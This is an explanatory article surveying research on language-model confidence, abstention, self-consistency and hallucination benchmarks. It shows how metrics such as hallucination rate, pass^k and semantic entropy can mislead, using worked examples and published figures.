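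When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some medical topics and tested on others, its predictions correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were far too high on many questions where the model reliably picked a wrong answer. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84). When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions followed concentration again. In general, the less a question resembled the training data, the closer the prediction was to concentration.

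Their explanation is that a model has learned its own track record on questions close to its training data, much as an outside observer could. Elsewhere, its only signal is how settled its answer is. All ten models were small and answered without written reasoning, so larger ones may do better. But a model that has learned a falsehood as thoroughly as a truth may have no internal sign of the error, and it isn't obvious why size would change that.

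Moon tested more directly whether such training teaches self-knowledge. Moon trained one copy of OLMo 3 7B to decide when to abstain using its own record, and a second copy using another model's record. The first copy was no better at choosing which questions to answer, so Moon concluded that it had learned which questions are difficult and nothing specific to itself. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, training on the model's own record gave a slight advantage.

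### Games instead of reports

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests metacognition through models' choices instead of asking them how confident they are. The idea comes from animal research, where an animal can decline a trial if it is unsure. In the Delegate Game, a model must maximise its team's score by either answering each question or passing it to a simulated teammate whose past results it has seen. A model that can tell when it is likely to be wrong should pass those questions to the teammate.

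Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 without its reasoning mode. He compared each decision with whether the model had answered the same question correctly in an earlier test, after removing the effect of visible cues such as the question's subject and length. The two were still correlated for many models, but never above 0.3. The correlation with how spread out the model's token probabilities had been was higher, reaching nearly 0.5. Few models showed the ability on all four question sets, though newer ones generally did better.

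The models also relied on cues that misled them. Several passed on questions with numerical answers more often than on other questions, although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better partner would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set and 8.6 on another.

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong and must give a different one without seeing the first. To do this reliably, it has to predict what it would have said. As a control, Ackerman told the model instead that its answer had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often in the game than in the control, but at best about half as much as they should have. On both question sets that Ackerman analysed in detail, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers in a way that simpler strategies,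 such as adding noise, couldn't explain.

These findings conflict less with Moran and Whiting's than they appear to. Ackerman controlled for how hard a question looks, and in some analyses these controls included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. But a question can be easy for college-educated people and still be too hard for most language models. Some of the correlation Ackerman found could therefore be the shared sense of difficulty that Moran and Whiting describe.

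### From confidence to a decision

Confidence influences what models do. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the models' confidence. They then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, and its effect was about ten times as large as that of the other predictors they tried, such as the type of question. They also changed Gemma 3's internal states directly. Shifting these towards the pattern typical of high confidence made the model abstain less, and the opposite shift made it abstain more.

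In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, they decided whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in area under the ROC curve. In the four models without written reasoning, token probabilities predicted both about equally well. After Kumaran removed the part of these four models' stated confidence that token probabilities could account for, the remainder still predicted the decision (median area 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly expresses a readiness to commit to an answer. If so, a model whose abstentions match its stated confidence may still abstain on the wrong questions.

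A model that acts sensibly on its confidence should also abstain more when the penalty for mistakes is larger. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tests this with a framework named RiskEval. The researchers told ten models that a right answer would earn 1 point and a wrong one would lose between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the run. Over that range, the confidence needed to justify an answer rises from 9% to 99%. The models rarely abstained, and they did so at about the same rate whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence also barely changed. Explicitly instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer had almost no effect.

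The researchers then applied the optimal rule themselves, discarding any answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. The table gives results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled to the size of the penalty.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, own decisions | Score, rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
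| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

On questions this hard, the models' confidence estimates and their decisions were both poor. The results don't support the paper's stronger interpretation of these gains, that models have useful information about their uncertainty and fail to use it. Even with the rule, all ten models scored below 0, which is what a model would score by never answering. GPT-5-nano came closest, probably because the rule discarded nearly all of its answers. A penalty of 10 requires 91% confidence, and its average confidence was 51%. Gemini-3-Flash was so overconfident that many of its wrong answers still got through.

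Moon separated the two problems by telling small open models the probability that their answer was right. Their decisions to answer or abstain still hardly depended on the threshold in the prompt, so poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The wording of the prompt mattered far more. With a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% on average. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. If a benchmark reports only how often a model abstains, a model that is merely following a format could therefore look cautious.

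Larger models respond to the threshold to some extent. Moon cites a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% they all scored worse than a model that never answers. The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested also abstained more under stricter thresholds. But according to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when told to answer if it was more than 10% confident, even though each question had four options and a blind guess would be right 25% of the time.

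*MetaLoop* (Petrova, Burden and Wynne) tested both whether models know when they are wrong and whether they act on it. It gave 12 frontier models and 460 people seven tasks covering uncertainty, decisions based on it and learning from feedback. Most of the models had usable confidence, but only one combined good calibration with rational bets on its own answers. Highly accurate models routinely approved their own errors. People also fell short, but they were too afraid of losses, while the models were overconfident. The published summary doesn't name the models, so readers can't yet check whether the one that did well on both calibration and betting was among the newest.

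### Prompting for restraint

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve models' decisions by changing only the prompt. They asked each model to state its confidence, told it the payoffs (1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining) and gave it five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model abstained, they made it guess afterwards, which showed whether the answer it had withheld was right.

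Without the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions about obscure facts and got 53% of those answers wrong. With the prompt, it answered 56%, got 36% of those wrong, and kept 81% of its right answers. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B also improved. But under the announced scoring rule, answering makes sense only above 70% confidence, and GPT-5 mini's answers were right 64% of the time. It scored about 0.34 points per question, up from −0.05 without the prompt but below the 0.4 it would have scored by never answering.

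Zong and colleagues also tried extreme rewards and penalties, without the five principles. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 left GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40 lowered that share to 29%. At that reward, abstaining scores far more than a right answer, so the model should always have abstained, but it still gave 68% of the right answers it had.

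The same weakness appears when models carry out tasks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each made up of a task the model should complete and a variant it should decline. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, handling 59.5% of the pairs correctly. Gemini 3 Flash completed 91.7% of the tasks it should have completed but declined only 43.6% of those it should have declined.

### What a high score supports

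A high discrimination score is evidence that a model's low-confidence answers are more likely to be wrong than its high-confidence ones, but only if the questions resemble those in the test and confidence is measured in the same way. The score doesn't show that the model will withhold the low-confidence answers on its own. To find that out, an evaluator has to raise the stakes on the same questions and record whether the model abstains more, and whether the answers it withholds are mostly wrong.

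A buyer also can't assume that a newer model has the ability because an older one did. Ackerman found improvement over time, but Cacioli found that metacognitive calibration improved with scale in the GPT-5.4 family, worsened in Qwen and stayed flat in Gemma. Apart from MetaLoop, whose models are unnamed, none of these studies tested a model released after July 2026, so the results may understate what current models can do.

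Even when the score is high and the questions are similar, it is a poor guide to errors that the model makes with confidence. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) had GPT-4.1 nano decide whether invented patients had probable Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. On the 108 trials with a right answer, the model was correct 93.5% of the time and its confidence had an ROC area of 0.876. But five of its seven errors came from one of the 12 conditions, which combined moderate signs of Alzheimer-type decline with conflicting evidence. It got only four of the nine trials in that condition right, with an average confidence of 73%. The sample is tiny, since those nine trials used only three patient descriptions, but a doctor who relied on the overall score would have had no warning about such patients.

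## Does giving the same answer every time show that it is right?

A doctor who doubts a model's answer can ask again. If the second answer contradicts the first, at least one is wrong. If the two match, the doctor learns less, because models can repeat their mistakes.

Self-consistency has two uses. The first is as a detector. Software samples several answers to a question and flags them as unreliable if they disagree, which gives an output-level score. This doesn't require ground truth, so it can run on questions that nobody has answered yet. The second use is to measure a model's reliability. Evaluators ask the model each test question several times and count the questions it gets right every time, which gives a model-level score and requires ground truth.

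### Asking several times and comparing

The simplest method is majority voting. The model answers a question several times, perhaps ten, and the software returns the most common answer. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this for language models in 2023 to get more right answers, and called it self-consistency. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it produced substantial gains over the model's single most likely answer. Developers then began to use the majority's share of the answers as a confidence score. If six of ten answers to the question about the Sydney Harbour Bridge are 1932, the confidence is 60%.

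Voting needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, extended the idea to longer text. It samples several more answers to the same prompt and checks each sentence of the original answer against them. The assumption is that a model repeats facts it has learned but invents different details each time it makes something up. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, includes a similar method that breaks five answers into separate claims and compares the answers in pairs:

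agreement = claims found in both answers / claims found in either answer

If two short biographies make four claims each and share three, they contain five distinct claims in total, so their agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. The hallucination score is 1 minus the average agreement over all ten pairs.

Semantic entropy handles answers that differ in wording but mean the same. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* in 2024. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a version with three steps:

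1. The model answers the question five times.
2. A smaller language model checks each pair of answers for whether each implies the other. If so, they go into the same group.
3. The software computes the entropy over the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in a group.

If six of ten answers mean 1932, three mean 1931 and one means 1930, the entropy is 1.30 bits. If all ten mean the same year, the entropy is 0, whether that year is 1932 or 1931.

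These detectors work well on errors that vary from one try to the next. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy on four open models and two sets of factual questions. Where the errors varied, semantic entropy had an ROC area of 0.82 to 0.92. Simple agreement can do well even when a test includes every kind of error. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) had models answer each question eight times. For two sizes of the open model Qwen3, agreement had an ROC area of 0.92 to 0.96 on a standard set of mathematics problems and 0.81 to 0.89 on four other sets.

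Plain majority voting is hard to improve by adding other signals. Althoubi gave more weight to votes with higher confidence, using seven methods on eight models and five sets of questions. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain majority voting. The weighted vote chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when it differed, it was right only slightly more often than not.

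### Right once or right every time

Reliability scores come in two versions with confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the share that it gets right in all k. If p is the model's chance of being right on a given question, then

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = average of p^k

with both averages taken over the questions. Pass@k suits work that someone can check cheaply, such as code that has to pass a set of tests, since a developer can throw away the failures. Someone who acts on whichever answer comes first should look at pass^k.

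If a model were 97% accurate and each try were independent of the others, pass^4 would be 0.97^4, or about 88.5%. But the result depends on how the errors are spread over the questions. Here are three invented models, all of them right 97% of the time on a single try:

| Spread of errors over 100 questions | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 97% chance of being right on every question | 99.9999% | 88.5% |
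| 94 questions always right, 6 right half the time | 99.6% | 94.4% |
| 97 questions always right, 3 always wrong | 97% | 97% |

In the top row, the next try after a wrong answer still has a 97% chance of being right. In the middle row, a wrong answer means that the question is one of the six hard ones, so the next try has only a 50% chance of being right. In the bottom row, the next try after a wrong answer will also be wrong. Tries are correlated whenever some questions are harder for the model than others. For a given accuracy, this correlation raises pass^k and lowers pass@k.

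Zhang and colleagues examined where this correlation comes from when the majority answer was wrong. They estimated how often GPT-4.1 gave each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent tries at those rates. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. For five open-weight models, it reproduced nearly all of it. So repeated tries behave much like independent draws from a distribution in which a particular answer is already more likely. Extra tries show more precisely which answer the model gives most often, but they don't add evidence that the answer is true.

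Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam around pass^k and grouped its prompts into families of four similar ones. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that under their main measure, family pass^4, a model gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers are right, four for each prompt. If tries were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would score 0.97^16, or 61%. The top five models averaged 85.8%, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of the families. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single tries and 92.4% of families right. With independent tries, it would have got 70% of families right.

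All five also scored 100% on family pass@4, the lenient version of the measure, so their failures were intermittent and asking again would have a good chance of exposing them. Across the 18 models, the lenient and strict scores differed by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had failed it at least once in four tries, so the 85.8% doesn't estimate how reliable these models are on simple questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who uses a model only for text would see a different rate. People also missed some of the prompts. According to Faisal, human raters got 90.8% right on a single attempt, less than the best models did.

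Tests run in quick succession miss changes that occur over weeks. In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks for its study *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. It counted a chatbot as consistent if it gave materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. Many answers were reliable, but consistency clearly failed in a handful of cases. A Turkish news report on the study, TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, identifies the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and describes one such case. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several of them answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship.

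A changed answer can be a correction. In an earlier trial by Full Fact, some chatbots corrected their errors within days, often citing the charity's articles. An answer that stays the same can also become wrong when the facts change. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Anyone scoring consistency over time therefore has to check each answer against the facts on the day the model gave it.

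### When a model repeats its mistake

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 90 of them it is right in 95% of samples, and on the other 10 it repeats a misconception in 90% of samples. Taking one sample per question gets about 86 right. Voting over ten samples per question gets about 90 right, because it removes the occasional slips on the 90 questions. Voting doesn't correct the misconceptions, which look nearly as consistent as the right answers. On average, 9 out of 10 samples agree on a misconception, compared with 9.5 on a right answer.

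A cautious user might accept an answer only if all ten samples agree. They agree on 60% of the 90 questions (0.95^10) and 35% of the other ten (0.9^10), so the user accepts about 54 right answers and 3.5 wrong ones. The error rate falls from 10% to 6%, but the user also rejects 36 right answers. Unanimity is weak evidence here because it is only 1.7 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one. If the wrong answers were scattered, so that all ten samples agreed on a wrong answer only 1% of the time, unanimity would be 60 times as likely for a right answer, and almost every unanimous answer would be right. The strength of agreement as evidence therefore depends on how often a model repeats the same error.

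Majority voting can make a right answer less likely. If a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote over many tries will almost always pick the wrong one. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Althoubi cites a finding by Utkarsh Bahuguna that majority voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of these questions for one small model and on 66% for another.

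### How many errors repeat?

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan and colleagues, 2026) counts an error as repeated if at least two of three sampled answers agree and none of the three is right. For example, one model answered baseball all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, but he is a footballer. On three sets of factual questions, repeated errors made up 59% to 77% of all errors for Qwen2.5 7B and 62% to 67% for Llama 3.1 8B. The share was 16% to 30% for Dream 7B, which fills in a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. But LLaDA 8B works in a similar way and its share was 65% to 77%, so this design doesn't explain Dream's lower share.

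Two out of three is a lenient standard. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used 50 answers per question, which 53 students on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The table shows the GPQA Diamond results when the models answered without first writing out their reasoning. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Model | Majority answer right | At least 80% agreement | Of those, wrong | Share of all errors with at least 80% agreement |
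|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 71% |

Someone who trusted GPT-4.1 whenever 40 of its 50 answers agreed would have been wrong about half the time. On 28% of the questions, it was consistently wrong for every student who asked. The students wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact version of each model, so Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more often than GPT-4.1 mini's did, but were no more accurate. Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the answer key, because a few questions seemed ambiguous or mislabelled.

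Part of the agreement came from the order of the options rather than the science. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Both models also avoided option D, regardless of where the right answer was. Repeating a multiple-choice question word for word can therefore make an answer look settled when it partly depends on the option's position, and shuffling the options is an easy way to check for this.

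*HACK* (2025) covers only hallucinations on questions for which the model has the right answer. Between 9% and 43% of these hallucinations came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty (one measure was semantic entropy). The three studies define repeated errors too differently to give a common figure, but they show that such errors are far from rare and that their share has to be measured for each model. In one comparison by Darshan and colleagues, LLaDA and Dream both got 347 questions wrong, but only 67 of these were repeated errors for both.

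### What the detectors miss

Tan and colleagues set a much stricter standard for what they call a self-consistent error. The model's most likely answer must be wrong, and 15 further samples must all mean the same thing. On these errors, the ROC area for semantic entropy was between 0.36 and 0.54, no better than chance and sometimes worse. This follows almost directly from the definition, because semantic entropy measures disagreement and the researchers selected errors that had none. Right answers sometimes vary, so they can have higher entropy than the errors.

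Darshan and colleagues recognised this circularity in their results, so they also tried measures they had not used to sort the errors, such as how much the wording of the full responses varied. Repeated errors were still harder to detect for every model and question set, but the difference was smaller.

Tests that target misconceptions show the weakness without any need to sort the errors. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong, and models learn many of the same false beliefs from human writing. In *The Confidence Manifold*, semantic entropy had an area under the curve of only 0.58 on this test. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) applied several detectors to 16 models and found that the detectors' scores tracked whether an answer survived changes to the prompt more closely than whether it was right. The trained confidence predictors of Yax and colleagues had a similar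 weakness. Outside their training data, they mostly tracked how settled an answer was.

Other signals catch some of the errors that agreement misses. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 95%. On these, self-consistency had an area under the curve of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B, while the small uncertainty remaining in the network's final layer gave 0.69 and 0.73. Predictors that Tan and colleagues trained on internal states reached 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when the training and test questions came from the same set.

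### Do better models repeat fewer mistakes?

Tan and colleagues counted the errors made by nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between tries, but they repeated the same wrong answer about as often as smaller models did, or slightly more often. Asking again could therefore expose a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

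Having a model write out its reasoning has a similar effect. Qwen3 can answer with or without written reasoning, so Althoubi could compare the same network in both modes. With reasoning, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on mathematics, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. But reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

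Results for stronger models are mixed. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on questions from the US law school admission test, with each model answering each question five times. Voting had no meaningful effect on accuracy. It would have removed most random errors, so many of the remaining errors were probably persistent. On Humanity's First Exam, by contrast, the top models' failures were intermittent. The two tests differ in difficulty and in how the questions were chosen, and neither result establishes which kind of error is more common in ordinary use.

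A second model can catch some errors that repetition can't. Only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors were ones that Llama 3.1 70B also made consistently. When Tan and colleagues combined their predictor with one that used a second model's internal states, the area on self-consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93.

But models can make the same mistakes, so agreement between two of them isn't independent confirmation. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the GPQA questions. Where GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases. Their general preferences for certain letters would have produced about five matches. On six of the questions, all four models were wrong. On one of these, they all answered D but the answer key lists B, so either the models from both companies share a mistake or the key is wrong.

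## What does a low hallucination rate show?

A hallucination benchmark can expose a false answer that a model gives every time, which asking again can't do, because a grader compares each answer with ground truth. To turn the results into a rate, the evaluator divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions, the number of answers the model gave, or the number of questions it didn't get right. The same model can look very reliable on one of these measures and very unreliable on another.

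### Wrong answers as a share of what?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, calculates the hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't get right. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a date or a number. The model can't use a search engine or other tools, and the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer.

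A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question, for example, asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, then

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

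net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a correct one adds, so answering improves the expected score when the model's confidence is above 50%.

Here are two invented models that each face 1,000 questions and give no partially correct answers:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 20 |
| Wrong | 200 | 10 |
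| Abstained | 200 | 970 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly (hallucination rate) | 50% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 25% | 33% |
| Net score | 40 | 1 |

Model Y's hallucination rate is about 50 times lower than model X's, but an answer from model Y is more likely to be wrong.

Jackson and colleagues designed the rate to show how a model behaves when it can't answer a question correctly, and model Y does behave better in that situation. But the rate treats every abstention as a question the model couldn't answer, even if the model withheld a right answer. Suppose model X starts to withhold 200 of its right answers. It now has 400 right answers, 200 wrong ones and 400 abstentions, so its hallucination rate falls from 50% to 33%, although it makes as many mistakes as before. If model X instead learns the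 answers to 100 questions that it used to decline, it has 700 right answers, 200 wrong ones and 100 abstentions. Its rate then rises to 67%, although it answers more questions correctly and makes no more mistakes.

The net score avoids this problem, because a model loses a point for every right answer it withholds. But very different models can get the same net score. Model X's 40 is also the score of a model with 400 right answers and no wrong ones, and of a model with 700 right and 300 wrong, an error rate of 30%. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in their first ranking.

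Certifying outputs requires knowing what share of the model's answers are wrong and what share of questions it answers (its coverage). A reader can estimate both from the published figures. Accuracy minus net score gives the percentage of questions the model got wrong, and adding accuracy to that gives the percentage it answered, excluding partially correct answers. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives the share of answers that are wrong.

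The same subtraction can reveal a wrong denominator. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a newsletter article about an earlier ranking, describes the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It then gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which add up to 142%. The model's net score was 13, so it got about 41% of the questions wrong (54 minus 13), which is close to 88% of the 46% it didn't get right.

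### A rate of 1% from a model that knows very little

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. The model, from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB, has only 1 billion parameters and ran without written reasoning. The next lowest rate was 12%. In the spring, before MiniCPM5-1B came out, Artificial Analysis listed a version of Grok 4.20 as having the lowest rate, at 17%.

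MiniCPM5-1B has a low hallucination rate because it hardly ever answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), it declined the vast majority of the questions and had a net score of −1. Allowing for rounding, a hallucination rate of 1% means that the model got at most about 1.5% of the questions wrong. A net score of −1 means that it gave more wrong answers than right ones, so it got at most about 1% right. It must have declined, or answered only partially, about 98% of the questions.

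Other tests also suggest that MiniCPM5-1B has little knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-1B* page reports that the version with written reasoning scored 27.8% on GPQA Diamond, little more than the 25% expected from guessing.

On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user asked OpenBMB whether its model's low hallucination rate was a mistake, and offered to advertise it as a record if it wasn't. OpenBMB replied that the figure was probably real but came from frequent refusals, and should be read alongside the model's accuracy and how often it answers. OpenBMB's model card, *MiniCPM5 1B*, mentions training on two sets of trivia questions that the model had to answer from memory, which may be where it learned to decline.

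Artificial Analysis (2026) reports more complete figures for MiniCPM5-2B, a larger model in the same family. The model attempted 29% of the questions, got 8% right and had a net score of −12, so it got about 20% wrong. Qwen3.5 9B, a bigger model from Alibaba, got 16% right and had a net score of −53, so it got about 69% wrong. Their hallucination rates were 22% and 82%. But about 70% of MiniCPM5-2B's answers were wrong, compared with about 80% of Qwen's, so most of the difference in hallucination rate comes from how often each model answers.

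Declining to answer still does some good. Over 100 such questions, MiniCPM5-2B would give 20 false answers and Qwen would give 69. Artificial Analysis calls abstaining more honest than guessing, which seems right, but a model's willingness to abstain doesn't show that the answers it does give are trustworthy.

### Three measures, three leaders

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy and now has 3,000. Its standings have a different leader for each measure. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (54) and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%). The published scores for the first two models are enough to estimate the other figures, if one ignores partially correct answers:

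| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Declined | about 10% | about 37% |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | about 24% | about 7% |

Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice for someone who can't check the answers. Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answers about nine more questions in every hundred, so someone who can easily check the answers might choose it instead.

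Gemini 4 Argon's 4% is harder to interpret. The model isn't among the top three on net score, so it can't have got more than about half of the questions right. If r is the hallucination rate and c is now the accuracy as a fraction, then, again ignoring partially correct answers,

share of given answers that are wrong = r(1 − c) / (c + r(1 − c))

A model with a 4% hallucination rate gives wrong answers to 4% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly and declines to answer the rest. The share of its answers that are wrong is about 4% if its accuracy is 50%, 14% if its accuracy is 20%, and 66% if its accuracy is 2%. Readers who don't know a model's accuracy can therefore learn almost nothing from its hallucination rate about how far to trust an answer.

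Artificial Analysis now also uses the two figures separately in its overall ranking of models, giving accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that declined every question would get zero for accuracy and full marks for avoiding hallucination.

### The same recognition, different rates

The choice of denominator also affects comparisons between models that seem equally knowledgeable. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) builds its questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and works. Each question names a randomly chosen entry, such as the actor Robin Williams, and asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three specific facts, such as his occupation, place of birth and children. Software first checks whether the model declined to answer. If it didn't, the software compares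 the response with a description of the entry and counts the response as a hallucination if the two differ too much. It checks the three facts only in responses that pass.

Two of the 25 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, both gave a matching response to 38.8% of the questions. Llama declined 31.2% of the questions and Gemma only 2.5%. Robertson and colleagues report hallucinations both as a share of all responses and as a share of those in which the model didn't decline. The last row of this table applies the AA-Omniscience formula to the same results:

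| Hallucinations as a share of | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 30% | 59% | 29 points |
| Responses in which the model didn't decline | 44% | 60% | 17 points |
| Responses that didn't match | 49% | 96% | 47 points |

Llama does better in all three rows, and all three correctly describe the same responses. But a buyer who saw only the last row would think Llama was about twice as trustworthy, even though 44% of the overviews it gave were about something else or too far from the description.

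The two models may also differ in knowledge. Llama could have recognised some of the entries it declined, in which case its 38.8% would understate its knowledge. An answer can also match a description without being true. The software's verdicts at this stage agreed with human judgement 79% of the time.

KGHaluBench also gives credit for declining. A model can earn up to three points for a response, one for each fact, and gets one point if it declines. A model that declined every question would therefore earn about a third of the points. Six of the 25 models scored lower than that on the benchmark's main accuracy measure.

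### Longer answers

A hallucination rate measured on short factual questions may be a poor guide to other work, even with a sensible denominator, because a report or legal memo makes many claims where a short answer makes one. If a model gets each claim wrong 2% of the time and the errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98^20). Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers that chance, but it still grows with length.

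On KGHaluBench, only about 12% of the larger commercial models' responses failed the first check on average, but about 40% had one of the three requested facts wrong. The benchmark counts a missing fact as wrong, so some of these responses were incomplete rather than false.

HalluHard, from researchers at EPFL in Switzerland and two German institutes, tests longer exchanges. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, the researchers wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model then asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, so the tested model answered three times. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 53.8% without search and 38.2% with it. These models date from late 2025, and current ones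 probably do better.

GPT-5 Thinking with web search gets 95.1% right on SimpleQA, a well-known set of short factual questions. About 3% of the benchmark's items are estimated to be faulty, which leaves little room for improvement. But GPT-5 Thinking's successor, also with web search, hallucinated in more than a third of HalluHard cases. HalluHard's questions are deliberately difficult, so neither figure is an estimate for ordinary use.

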